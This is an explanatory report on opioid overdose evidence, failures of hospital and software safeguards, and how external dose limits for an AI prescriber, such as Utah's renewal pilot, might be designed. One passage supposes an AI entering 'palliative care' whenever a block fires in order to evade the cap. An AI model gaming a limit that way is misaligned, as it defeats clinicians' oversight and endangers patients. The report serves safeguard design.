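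Bohnert and colleagues studied only deaths. *Association between opioid prescribing patterns and opioid overdose-related deaths* (2011) compared 750 patients of the US veterans' health service who died of accidental prescription opioid overdoses with a random sample of about 155,000 patients who received opioids. Among patients with chronic pain, those whose maximum prescribed dose was 100 mg or more had about seven times the risk of fatal overdose of those prescribed less than 20 mg, an absolute difference of about 0.25 percentage points.

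Both studies put everyone above 100 mg into one group. *Cohort Study of the Impact of High-Dose Opioid Analgesics on Overdose Mortality*, by Dasgupta, Jonsson Funk and colleagues, had enough patients to use 15 dose groups. It linked North Carolina's prescription records for 2010 to the state's death records. The table combines the 15 groups into five and divides the deaths in each by the patient-years. The rates from the study's statistical model are higher but follow the same pattern.

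| Average daily dose (MME) | Share of patient-years | Deaths | Deaths per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 98 | 0.8 |
| 40 to 59.9 | 21% | 90 | 2.0 |
| 60 to 99.9 | 13% | 81 | 2.8 |
| 100 to 199.9 | 4% | 85 | 8.7 |
| 200 or more | 2% | 124 | 35.1 |

Patients who averaged less than 100 MME a day accounted for 269 of the 478 deaths, or 56%. A cap of 100 MME would have left most of those prescriptions unchanged. A cap of 40 MME would have affected 40% of all treatment and still permitted the average doses of 98 people who died.

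### Why the studies do not give a safe dose

Dividing patients at 100 MME can make a smooth rise in risk look like a step. If risk increases steadily with dose, the group above any dividing line will have a higher overdose rate than the group below it. Dowell and colleagues note that researchers chose cut points such as 20, 50 and 100 MME for their own purposes. Dasgupta and colleagues found no jump in risk at 100 or 120 MME, and suggest that people settled on 100 partly because they prefer round numbers.

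Bohnert and colleagues later looked directly for a threshold. They matched 221 veterans who had died of an overdose with 221 similar veterans who had not, according to the University of Michigan's *The dose makes the poison*. On average, a veteran who died had been prescribed a higher dose than 71% of the comparison group. If dose were unrelated to overdose death, that figure would be 50%. The two groups' doses still overlapped heavily. A quarter of those who died were on 30 MME a day or less, and a quarter of the others were on 45 or more. Merrill, in *No Clear Opioid Dose Threshold for Opioid Overdose Death Risk*, concludes that no prescribed dose eliminates the risk or can guide policy on dose limits.

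The dose may not have caused all of the extra deaths. Kraemer reports that the patients on the highest doses in Dunn's study were more likely to smoke, to have other illnesses and to have a history of depression or treatment for substance abuse. Dasgupta and colleagues had no information on illness, and they say their study's greatest limitation is that it compared patients who differed in more than dose.

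Newer data on deaths from any cause also point to differences between patients as part of the explanation. *Comparative risk of mortality in new users of prescription opioids* covers people in Britain, the US and Canada who started opioids for pain not caused by cancer. Compared with US patients on less than 50 MME, those on 50 to 120 MME had 1.9 times the risk of death, and the risk rose at each step to 11.5 times for those on 200 or more. In Britain, the risk compared with patients on less than 50 MME was 5.3 times as high at 50 to 120 MME but only 4.2 times as high at 120 to 200. If dose alone explained the deaths, the British figure should have kept rising. Some of those patients may have received opioids because they were already gravely ill.

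In North Carolina, patients who received both opioids and benzodiazepines died of overdoses at a rate of 7.0 per 10,000 patient-years, compared with 0.7 for opioids alone. The difference was 2.8 deaths per 10,000 at opioid doses below 75 MME and 45.8 at 300 MME or more. Dasgupta and colleagues also reported that 80% of opioid patients received a benzodiazepine, but that cannot be right. At a death rate of 7.0 per 10,000, it would mean more than 1,200 deaths, and only 478 patients died. The tenfold difference in death rates is still a good reason to lower an AI's dose ceiling when the patient also takes a sedative.

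### How guideline numbers became rules

Early opioid dose thresholds were advisory. *The impact of opioid prescribing guidelines on opioid dispensation* traces them from Washington State's 2007 guideline, which advised doctors to consult a pain specialist if a patient on 120 MME or more had not substantially improved. The CDC's 2016 guideline set lower thresholds, advising caution from 50 MME a day and strong justification from 90.

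The 2016 guideline was voluntary and meant for primary care doctors treating chronic pain outside cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care. But its numbers can easily be copied into a law or a claims system without those conditions. Dowell and colleagues report that about half of US states have limited first opioid prescriptions for acute pain to seven days or less, and that many insurers and pharmacies did the same. Some states and health systems also set dose limits with few exceptions. According to *Opioid deprescribing*, policies that treated the CDC's thresholds as hard limits encouraged doctors to taper or stop opioids abruptly.

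Some organisations applied the limits to people the guideline did not cover, including cancer patients and people taking medication for opioid addiction. Others applied them more carefully. For example, *Opioid prescriptions among the World Trade Center Health Program population* describes a performance measure for high-dose prescribing that excludes patients with cancer.

When the CDC revised its opioid guideline in 2022, its expert advisers agreed that doctors needed dose thresholds as benchmarks. But several feared that a figure in a main recommendation would become an absolute rule and lead to tapers that patients had not agreed to. They suggested putting the figures in the supporting text instead, and the CDC did so. It describes its dosage recommendations as guideposts.

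Treatment trials give some support to the 50 MME benchmark. Patients on 50 to 90 MME rated their pain only 0.26 points lower on a 10-point scale than patients on less than 50, and their daily functioning was no better. In one trial, pain and function did not differ between patients whose doses could be increased more freely and patients who stayed at the same dose. Raising a dose past 50 MME therefore usually increases the patient's risk and provides little additional pain relief.

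That argument applies to raising a dose. Dowell and colleagues say the dosage recommendations cover starting and increasing opioids, and that lowering a dose has its own benefits and risks. Many of the rigid policies did not account for this difference.

### What supply limits and database checks can change

A seven-day limit on first prescriptions has no effect on a doctor who already prescribes less. At four tablets a day, seven days is 28 tablets. In the Bronx trial of default quantities, the median opioid prescription was 15 tablets before the default changed, so the limit would not have affected a typical prescription there. At Yale New Haven, where the median after surgery was 30, it would have removed two tablets. The limit mainly affects unusually large first prescriptions. It also does not restrict the daily dose, so a week's supply could legally include a daily dose high enough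 to stop the patient's breathing.

Before-and-after comparisons can make these laws look more effective than they are. US opioid prescribing began to fall after 2012 and fell faster after the 2016 guideline, so prescriptions in a state that passed a law in 2017 would probably have dropped anyway. A fair evaluation would need to compare that state with similar states without the law, as the Bronx researchers needed clinics that kept their old defaults.

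The usefulness of a law that makes doctors check the state's prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) depends on what the database contains. Dasgupta and colleagues describe North Carolina's database as it was in 2010. Pharmacies had up to two weeks to report a prescription, so a patient could collect a second supply before the first appeared. The database also left out drugs dispensed by veterans' and military pharmacies and by clinics that treat opioid dependence. A patient who received methadone at one of those clinics could look like someone who took no opioids. Reporting is now much faster, but an AI that treated an empty record as proof that a patient takes no opioids could still be wrong.

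PDMP checks are most likely to help with patients who use many doctors or pharmacies. In Tennessee, people who had four or more prescribers, four or more pharmacies, or more than 100 MME a day accounted for 55% of overdose deaths. A doctor could see all three in the database.

Many people who overdose have no recent opioid prescription. Of the 629 people who died of opioid painkiller overdoses in North Carolina in 2010, 151 (24%) had collected no opioid tablets or patches in the previous year. *Impact of 30-day prescribed opioid dose trajectory on fatal overdose risk* followed 5.3 million patients in one state and recorded 797 opioid overdose deaths. About 22% of those who died had prescriptions for 90 MME or more both at the last check before the overdose and 30 days earlier, while 26% had no opioid prescription at either time. *Trends in prescription opioid use and dose trajectories before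 opioid use disorder* studied 227,038 insured adults newly diagnosed with opioid addiction or overdose. It found that 35% had filled no opioid prescription in the year before diagnosis, and that this share grew between 2006 and 2016.

These counts suggest the most that a prescribing limit could achieve, but they do not measure the effect of any law. *Evaluation of a Medicaid performance improvement project to reduce high-dose opioid prescriptions* examines a joint project by Oregon's Medicaid plans, which insure people on low incomes. It reports that overdoses had been falling in the year before the project began. Afterwards, the monthly trend rose by 0.57 overdoses per 100,000 members, enough to reverse the decline. Overdoses that involved heroin and those that did not both rose.

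The project may not have caused the rise. The analysis compares trends before and after a date, so anything else that changed around then, such as the illegal drug supply, could also explain it. But the result doesn't support the idea that fewer high-dose prescriptions will quickly reduce overdoses.

### What happens when doctors reduce or stop opioids

If high doses cause overdoses, lowering them should make patients safer. Most studies of patients whose doctors did this have found the opposite.

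Oliva and colleagues (2020) studied deaths from overdose or suicide among US veterans whose opioid treatment stopped. Stopping was associated with a higher risk of these deaths, especially after long treatment. *Gender Differences in Depression and Sex Hormones* reports that the risk was 1.67 times as high for people treated for up to 30 days and 6.77 times as high for those treated for more than 400 days.

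Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied opioid tapering, in which the dose falls without necessarily reaching zero. According to the American Pharmacists Association's *Patients on high doses of opioid analgesics risk overdose when tapering*, the study covered more than 113,000 patients who had taken higher doses for at least a year, and counted a reduction of at least 15% over 60 days as a taper. Patients had 9.3 overdoses per 100 person-years after a taper, compared with 5.5 without one. Mental health crises were also more frequent after a taper, at 7.6 per 100 person-years compared with 3.3.

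Faster tapers carried more risk. Each additional 10 percentage points in the steepest monthly dose cut was associated with 9% more overdoses and 18% more mental health crises. According to the passage from *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* in Drug War Facts, the risks were not confined to rapid tapers and were also greater for patients who started from higher doses.

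A doctor who suspects that a patient misuses opioids may taper the dose, and that patient was already more likely to overdose. The study's estimate of the harm from tapering would then include some of the risk that led the doctor to taper.

Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, tried to remove this bias. They selected nearly 200,000 insured people who had taken a stable dose of at least 50 MME for six months, and left out anyone with cancer or signs of misuse. They then analysed the records as if they were running a trial:

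1. They made three copies of each period of stable treatment and assigned one copy to each plan: keep the dose, taper it or stop abruptly.
2. Over the next four months, they dropped a copy once the patient's actual dose no longer fitted its plan.
3. They gave the remaining copies more or less weight, so that the three groups had similar ages, illnesses, doses and other drugs.
4. They counted overdoses, suicide attempts and recorded suicidal thoughts over about 11 months.

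A patient has to survive long enough to complete a taper, so a study that classifies patients by what they eventually did gives the taper group some months in which nobody could have died. Copying addresses this by counting an early overdose under every plan the patient was still following.

| Dose before | Overdose or suicide event, dose kept | Overdose or suicide event, dose tapered | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
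|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 89 MME | 0.69% | 0.62% | −0.07 (−0.20 to 0.10) |
| 90 to 199 MME | 1.02% | 1.23% | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.40) |
| 200 MME or more | 1.25% | 1.64% | 0.39 (0.15 to 0.64) |
| All patients | 0.96% | 1.10% | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.26) |

The increase was much smaller than in earlier studies, and Larochelle and colleagues think bias may explain part of the gap. They found no clear difference between stopping abruptly and keeping the dose, but only 1.8% of the treatment periods ended in an abrupt stop, so the study could have missed a substantial harm. Insurance claims also do not show people who died without reaching a doctor.

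*Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) compared 19,377 patients with themselves before their tapers. One to two years after the taper began, the rate of overdose or withdrawal was 1.57 times as high as before it. Differences between patients cannot explain this increase, but it could have occurred because patients' lives were already getting worse when their tapers began.

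Tapering may help some people. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* followed patients on long-term opioids in British Columbia. Stopping opioids was associated with more overdoses in every group, but tapering was associated with fewer overdoses among people with diagnosed opioid addiction who had not recently received medication for it. Larochelle and colleagues had excluded such patients, so the two results do not conflict.

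An increase of 0.15 percentage points is small for one patient, but an automated rule could taper many patients. If software tapered 100,000 people like those in Larochelle's study, there would be about 150 extra overdoses or suicide events within a year, assuming the taper caused the difference. For the same number of patients on 200 MME or more, there would be about 390. Larochelle and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support mandatory tapers or fixed dose thresholds for everyone on long-term opioids.

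### Exceptions for cancer pain, palliative care and long-term patients

A hard cap can force a taper even if nobody intends one. Suppose a patient has taken 120 MME a day for years and the enforcement layer has a cap of 90. If the code reduces the renewal to the cap, the patient's dose drops by 25% overnight, which exceeds the 15% threshold for a taper in these studies. If it rejects the renewal and nobody responds, the patient stops taking the opioid abruptly. An external limit on opioids therefore needs a way for a human to approve a dose above the cap.

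Patients with cancer pain and those in palliative or end-of-life care need this route because the CDC's benchmarks do not apply to them. The 2022 guideline also excludes pain from sickle cell disease. For someone who is dying, comfort may matter more than the long-term risk of addiction, and the right dose may rise week by week. A clinician could record the diagnosis once and set a dose limit for that patient that leaves room for increases.

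Patients on stable high doses need a different rule. Capping renewals at the last signed dose, as in the earlier oxycodone example, would let their treatment continue while blocking increases. Washington State has a similar rule for doctors, who must get a pain specialist's agreement before raising a long-term dose above 120 MME. US law already requires a practitioner to sign every oxycodone prescription, so the exception would add a decision to that existing step.

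Buprenorphine for addiction should not count towards an MME cap. Its effect on breathing plateaus as the dose rises, and Dowell and colleagues say that MME conversion factors should not guide doses for opioid addiction. Software that assigned it a conversion factor could block a treatment that keeps patients away from illegal opioids.

### Whether exceptions defeat the limit

Critics of exceptions can argue that a cap exempting everyone already above it would not change the doses of the people at greatest risk. In North Carolina, patients who averaged 100 MME or more accounted for 6% of treatment but 44% of the deaths among people with prescriptions. Most of the opioid supply might also be exempt. Bohnert told Bederka, in *Prescribed Dosage Associated With Opioid-Related Deaths*, that in some health systems as much as 70% of all prescribed opioids goes to the 5% of patients on the highest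 doses. Relatives or buyers may take some of those tablets.

In Bohnert's 2011 study, the link between high opioid doses and overdose death was strongest in people with cancer. Those on high doses had about 12 times the risk of those on the lowest doses, though the estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 4 to 33. The absolute difference in risk was 0.45 percentage points. Many people in severe pain would accept that risk, but it is a reason to give these patients naloxone and to keep checking their sedatives.

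The tapering studies give little reason to believe that forcing the dose down would prevent these deaths, and the case against exceptions depends on that claim. A cap with exceptions can still stop an AI from starting a new patient on 100 MME or raising a long-term patient's dose from 120 to 240 MME. An exempt patient would still face the limits on quantity, interval and early supply, which would catch some diversion.

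If the AI could grant the exception itself, it could bypass the limit, for example by entering "palliative care" whenever the code blocked an order. The code should therefore accept an exception only from a clinician's own login, for a named patient, with a maximum dose and an expiry date. Expiry should trigger a review, and the patient should stay on the same dose during it, because stopping the supply would cause the abrupt discontinuation that the exception was meant to prevent.

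Annual reviews of exceptions to the dose cap look feasible. In the study of 5.3 million patients, about 4% of those who did not die of an overdose were on 90 MME or more at both checks. A service with 100,000 opioid patients might therefore have about 4,000 exceptions. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 1,000 hours a year, roughly half of one clinician's working time. If exceptions rose to 20,000 with no change in the patients, clinicians would probably be approving them by habit, and the cap would have become a soft limit.

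## Case reports of overdoses that passed the controls

Case reports record how a single order got past the doctor, the software, the pharmacist and the nurse. Population studies, which compare death rates between groups of patients, don't include that detail. One well-documented case proves that there is a way past the controls, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The examples here come from two hospitals, a radiation machine and a software company. All predate AI prescribing, but an AI's orders would go through the same kinds of check.

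### Fentanyl doses at Mount Carmel

William Husel worked nights as the only doctor in the intensive care unit at Mount Carmel West, a hospital in Columbus, Ohio. From 2015 to 2018 he ordered single fentanyl doses of 500 to 2,000 micrograms, often with other opioids and sedatives, for critically ill patients as staff took them off ventilators. The Hospitalist reports that the hospital's 2016 guidelines gave a range of 50 to 100 micrograms for pain relief, and that 35 patients died after receiving large doses.

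Prosecutors charged Husel with 25 counts of murder. A judge dropped 11 of them, and in April 2022 a jury found him not guilty of the other 14, according to WOSU (2022). His lawyers argued that he was giving comfort care to dying patients. A murder conviction required proof that the drugs caused the deaths and that he intended to kill, so the verdict did not settle whether the doses were appropriate. The case is useful here only for showing how the drugs reached the patients.

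Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Husel gave many orders aloud instead of entering them in the electronic record, and that the hospital set maximum doses in that record only afterwards.

Nurses could skip the pharmacist's approval by overriding the drug cabinet. WOSU's *Mount Carmel Outlines Failed Safeguards Corrective Actions In New Plan* (2019) reports that state inspectors reviewed 27 patients and found that staff had taken drugs from the cabinet by override for 24 of them. A doctor told the inspectors that nothing in the machine prevented this. The hospital had a policy on overrides, but it was at most a soft limit because nurses could break it at the cabinet.

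Pharmacists saw some orders before the patient received the drug and others only afterwards. In one 2015 case, the pharmacy verified an 800-microgram dose 37 minutes after the patient died. WBNS's *Mount Carmel fined $477,000 in settlement agreement with board of pharmacy* reports the state board's allegations against two pharmacists, who neither admitted nor denied them. One allegedly approved 1,000 micrograms of fentanyl with 10 mg each of a sedative and another opioid, 19 minutes after a colleague approved the same combination for the same patient.

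Another pharmacist did question a 1,000-microgram order in 2017, and the doctor agreed to halve it. According to the inspectors' records, the reason was a fentanyl shortage.

The nurses were the last check, and prosecutors said they were inexperienced and in awe of Husel. The hospital's chief executive said staff had ignored its safeguards, while several employees told WOSU that the policies were unclear. The employees' complaint was justified for fentanyl. The hospital's guidance on withdrawing a ventilator did not list the drug, so a nurse who doubted a dose had no written maximum for that procedure to show the doctor.

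A hard limit of 100 micrograms per dose would have blocked every fentanyl order in the criminal case if both the ordering software and the cabinet had enforced it. Dying patients could still have had their pain relieved, because doctors usually give a small dose, watch the patient and give more if they see distress.

The hospital would also have needed a cumulative limit. Nurses took 32 vials of fentanyl from the cabinet within 21 minutes, in withdrawals of 20, five, three and four, apparently for the patient with the two identical approvals. A cap of five vials per withdrawal would have stopped only the first. The software could require a second doctor's approval above a set total, since some patients with high tolerance do need more. On a night shift with one doctor, a doctor outside the unit would have to be available by phone.

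Mount Carmel later restricted overrides to emergencies, but under its early changes nurses could easily get around the new limit on fentanyl by taking out another opioid. In January 2019, a pharmacist at a sister hospital told inspectors that nurses could now override the cabinet for only one 250-microgram dose of fentanyl, but could still override it for morphine and hydromorphone.

The judge said that jurors in the trial found it confusing that nobody had stated a maximum dose of fentanyl.

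### A unit error in San Francisco

In July 2013, 16-year-old Pablo Garcia went into the children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). He regularly took Septra, a brand of the antibiotic in the warfarin trial, to prevent infections. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, told the story in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

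Garcia's doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, which the software converted to 193 mg. A standard tablet contains 160 mg. Isegoria, a blog that quotes Wachter's account, explains that hospital policy did not let the pharmacist simply approve an order when the calculated dose and the tablet differed by more than 5%. The doctor had to enter it again. She typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the software read the number as milligrams per kilogram. For a patient of 38.5 kg, the order became

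160 × 38.5 = 6,160 mg, or 38½ tablets

The order then passed five more checks.

| Check | What it compared | Why the order passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dose alert | The order with the usual dose | The people who saw the alert dismissed it |
| Pharmacist's approval | The order with the 160 mg he expected | The number was right, and he missed the unit |
| Packing robot | The order with the stock on its shelves | The robot had the tablets, and nobody reviewed what it packed |
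| Nurse's judgement | The pile of tablets with her experience | She had doubts, but the head nurse was busy |
| Barcode scan | The packets with the order | They matched, because both contained the error |

Wachter explains in *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of the book, that the hospital required a pharmacist to approve every order before it reached a nurse. A pharmacist had once checked the robot's output too. A pharmacist quoted on Rough Type, the writer Nicholas Carr's blog, said the hospital dropped this check because it had paid so much for an accurate machine.

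According to GBH's *When Technology And Patient Care Collide* (2016), the nurse wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme, then scanned a packet and confirmed that the order was for that many tablets. He swallowed them all, later had a seizure, and survived.

The barcode scan was designed to catch a nurse giving the wrong packet, and it worked as designed. It could not catch a wrong order, and it made this one look more trustworthy. UCSF (2011) reported no errors in the robot's first 350,000 doses. By that measure, the robot might not have made an error in 2013 either, because it packed what the order specified. If a hospital used an AI to write orders and a barcode to check them, the scan would likewise show only whether the patient got what the AI ordered.

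A maximum dose in the ordering software would have stopped the order. Slackfeed (2015) quotes Wachter's account that UCSF considered such limits when it installed the system and decided against them. There is a reasonable case for that decision, because a teaching hospital treats people with rare diseases and runs drug trials, so a limit at the published maximum would block many correct orders. But a much higher limit would still be useful. A cap of ten Septra tablets per dose would rarely inconvenience anyone, and it is far below the 38½ tablets ordered.

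UCSF had instead applied its strictest rule to the least dangerous errors. Under its policy, pharmacists could not simply approve a dose about 20% larger than a tablet, yet the software allowed one more than 38 times as large as a tablet. The strict rule also contributed to the accident, because it made the doctor enter the order a second time. Any enforcement layer that rejects orders will create more of these second attempts. One precaution is to compare each corrected order with the one it replaces. The second order for Garcia was 32 times the first, so this comparison would have alerted the pharmacist, who had asked for a slightly smaller dose.

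### Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which killed or seriously injured patients. The operator entered the prescribed treatment at a keyboard, and the manufacturer relied on software to make sure the machine was set up to deliver it safely. In the accidents at Tyler, Texas, the operator quickly corrected an entry and the software missed the change.

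An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, hardware interlocks on that machine limited the consequences by physically preventing the beam from running in an unsafe state. After the accidents, the manufacturer added a circuit to the Therac-25 that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse, whatever the software does. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent safety mechanism. The circuit could have cut the overdoses short if the machine had included it from the start.

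The Therac-20 is also a warning about removing limits that seem unnecessary. It operated safely partly because of its interlocks, so its record did not prove that the software was correct. Similarly, an AI that has run behind a dose cap for a year without an overdose may have been sending dangerous orders throughout. Before a hospital relaxes the cap, it needs to check how many orders the cap blocked and what would have happened to those patients if the orders had gone through.

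A prescription has no radiation beam for hardware to shut off, so an AI prescriber's dose limit will usually be software too, which makes it harder to keep independent of the AI. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a follow-up written 30 years later, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. If the same faulty update can change both the AI and its dose limit, the hospital can't count the limit as a separate safeguard.

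Coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are fairly unusual causes of accidents. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions. The missing maximum dose at UCSF was one such omission, and debugging would not have found it.

### Paid alerts at Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied electronic health records to doctors. It made its money from drug advertising instead of software sales, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2020). Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) reports that Practice Fusion asked for and received nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to create an alert in its software that prompted doctors to prescribe extended-release opioids. In January 2020, the company agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations.

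The payment bought influence over the alert's design. Muoio reports in *Allscripts' Practice Fusion admits to illegal kickbacks from opioid maker* that "sponsorship" money let drug companies' marketing staff shape such alerts. *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the companies helped set the criteria for when a doctor would see an alert. Prosecutors said the pain alerts were inconsistent with CDC guidelines.

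The resulting orders were ordinary prescriptions for extended-release opioids, so later checks had little to catch. The doctor saw what looked like neutral medical advice inside the patient's record. The pharmacist received a validly signed prescription with no trace of the alert behind it. Record software must include clinical decision support, the general term for such prompts, but a certifier who confirmed the feature was present would not learn who had paid for its content. ICD10monitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company* adds that Practice Fusion made false statements to its certifier about whether the software met the requirements.

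MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme* cites court documents reporting more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019. That figure does not show how many doctors followed the advice or whether any patient overdosed as a result. The case is therefore evidence that someone can buy a prescribing rule, but it is weaker evidence of injury than the two hospital cases.

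An external limit coded to block extended-release opioids for anyone without a recent record of regular opioid use would have stopped some of the prescriptions. This would have enforced the CDC's advice to start with immediate-release opioids. It would not have protected existing opioid patients whom the alert moved to a more profitable product. It also would have helped only if somebody other than Practice Fusion controlled it, because a company that sold the criteria for an alert could also have sold those for a limit.

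### Who controls the rule

Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor protect a rule from the program it restricts, but not from an authorised employee who changes it for money or a manager who finds it inconvenient. An enforcement layer would therefore apply Practice Fusion's criteria as reliably as the CDC's.

Most organisations that could set an AI's dose limits have some interest in the result. A company that earns a fee for each renewal loses money on every order it blocks, so it has a reason to set generous caps. An insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, so its caps may be too tight. A hospital that is short of pharmacists may widen the exceptions to shorten the queue. These interests can affect the limits without any corruption. UCSF itself decided not to set maximum doses, and Mount Carmel chose how freely its cabinets could release opioids.

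It would help if the company that builds the AI could propose limits, but clinicians whose pay does not depend on the number of prescriptions approved them. Each rule would list who approved it, the date, the medical source for the number and any payment connected with it. At Practice Fusion, a false payment entry would at least have given investigators a specific statement to disprove.

Outside auditors could also test the rules without seeing the code. Every month, they might request extended-release oxycodone for a fictitious patient who has never taken an opioid and confirm that the system blocks it. If the request later passed, they would ask who had changed the rule. This audit could find a loosened limit, but a biased alert would be harder to detect because each recommendation might be defensible for that patient. Auditors would have to look for an unusual rise in one manufacturer's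 share of prescriptions.

Publishing the limits would let doctors and researchers check them too. Someone seeking extra tablets could then learn the rules, but if the cap is well enforced, knowing that the limit is 60 tablets would not help them get 61. There is a better case for keeping rules for detecting suspicious patterns private, since people can avoid a pattern once they know it.

The main objection to outside control is that distant rule-makers know little about individual patients, as the rigid use of the CDC's 2016 thresholds showed. One compromise is for an outside body to set a high ceiling that the developer cannot raise, while the hospital's pharmacists set tighter limits beneath it. Doctors would write any prescription above the ceiling themselves, without the AI. The outside body could then be slow and cautious without controlling every patient's pain relief.

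### Reports of harm from AI drug orders

No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a patient harmed by a drug order that an AI system placed. This is weak evidence that AI ordering is safe, because few AI systems have had the authority to place orders, and those with it may handle only low-risk drugs. Medication error reports also may not record whether an AI drafted the order, so a hospital could already have filed such a case as a doctor's mistake.

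Suppose that AI systems have placed 10,000 orders and that one harmful order in ten leads to a public report. Finding no reports would then be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a harm rate as high as

3 ÷ (10,000 × 0.1) = 0.3%

or about 30 harmed patients. Both inputs are invented for illustration. Nobody has published the real ones for AI orders as a whole, which is why the silence is so hard to interpret.

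Harm can also stay hidden for a long time even when many people could notice it. At Mount Carmel, pharmacists reported Husel's dosing to hospital officials in October 2018, more than three years after the earliest deaths in the case. The physician who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel points out in *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) that the San Francisco overdose became public because the hospital, its staff and the family agreed to let Wachter write about it. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, so parts of the software's history remain unknown.

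Larger collections of reports don't solve the problem. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analysed 583 reports of medication errors involving overrides in 2013 and 2014. Dispensing cabinets featured in 449 of them and opioids in 70. The reports confirm that the override route at Mount Carmel exists elsewhere, but they don't give an error rate, because the total number of overrides wasn't counted and a hospital with careful staff may file more reports than a dangerous one.

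Regulators could collect the missing numbers for AI orders from the start. Each order would need a field identifying the AI system and version, and each developer would have to report its total number of orders. Someone would also have to follow up a random sample of patients, including those who never complained, because when a patient stops breathing and dies at home, there may be no record linking the death to a renewal.

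## AI prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a telehealth company with a medical chatbot, runs the first of Utah's AI renewal pilots under a contract with the state, which announced it in January 2026. The AI is not allowed to renew opioids or other controlled drugs, so the pilot cannot show how well the AI would handle them. But the contract is the first public example of limits set by a state on an AI prescriber, and an opioid service would probably start from similar terms.

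### How a renewal works

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Although it is titled a draft, state officials and the company signed it in October 2025. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months when Doctronic's AI authorises a renewal. The company must follow the procedures in its proposal (Schedule B) and renew only the drugs listed in Schedule C.

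A renewal has five steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside company, using a federal standard for remote identity checks.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug, dose and directions from the picture and matches the name to the verified identity.
3. Doctronic searches Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a human clinician.
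4. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, how well it works, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The AI sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy, or escalates the case to a doctor.

The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal back to a doctor. Doctronic must tell the pharmacist that an AI produced the renewal, which answers one of the questions the law firm Quarles raised about the pilot.

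Doctors review less as the pilot progresses. In Phase 1, which the original contract set at the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase 2, for the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. In Phase 3, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The contract lists measures such as how often the AI and doctors agree, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

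Every prescription carries a doctor's name, even when no doctor has seen it. The licensing division agrees not to enforce its unprofessional conduct rules against a doctor who serves only as the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these doctors' licensing standards as "untouched". In the later phases, a pharmacist should not take the name as evidence that the doctor checked the dose.

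### Which kinds of excess the contract limits

The contract covers some routes to an excessive supply much better than others.

| Route | Limit in the contract | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | No change from the existing prescription | No separate maximum for each drug |
| Quantity | 30, 60 or 90 days' supply | No cap on the number of tablets |
| Frequency | A limited number of renewals per drug before the patient sees a clinician | No figures and no minimum interval |
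| Identity | Outside identity check, to prevent multiple accounts | Accounts with other companies |
| Total output | None after the review phases | The number of patients and renewals |

The dose rule compares each renewal with the patient's own prescription, like the rule that caught the 30 mg oxycodone order in the earlier example. This prevents dose increases, but any error in the original prescription carries over to the renewal. The rule also depends on the AI reading the label correctly, although the Surescripts search provides a second source.

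The limits are weakest on how often a patient can renew. A patient who gets a 90-day renewal might ask for another ten days later. A minimum interval between renewals would block the second order, but the contract describes the Surescripts search as a way to find a newer prescription, not an early request. Doctronic's software may check the dates anyway, and an insurer may refuse to pay for an early refill, but neither possibility establishes the most an AI could supply in a year.

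### What is on the list

Schedule C lists 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list includes ibuprofen, celecoxib and several other painkillers but no strong opioids, although Becker's Hospital Review reports that the pilot excludes pain drugs.

The list gives each drug's name and the conditions it treats, but usually no form, strength or maximum dose. For example, it includes ketorolac, which comes as tablets and eye drops, without specifying which form the AI may renew. The US label limits treatment with the tablets to five days because of the risk of bleeding and other serious harm, but the shortest renewal in the contract is 30 days.

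Doctronic's public drug list, the *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, has a similar problem. It excludes injectable drugs but gives Depo-Provera, a contraceptive injection, as a brand name for a permitted drug. Software that checked only the generic name could confuse the injection with tablets of the same drug, though the listing doesn't prove that the AI would renew the injection.

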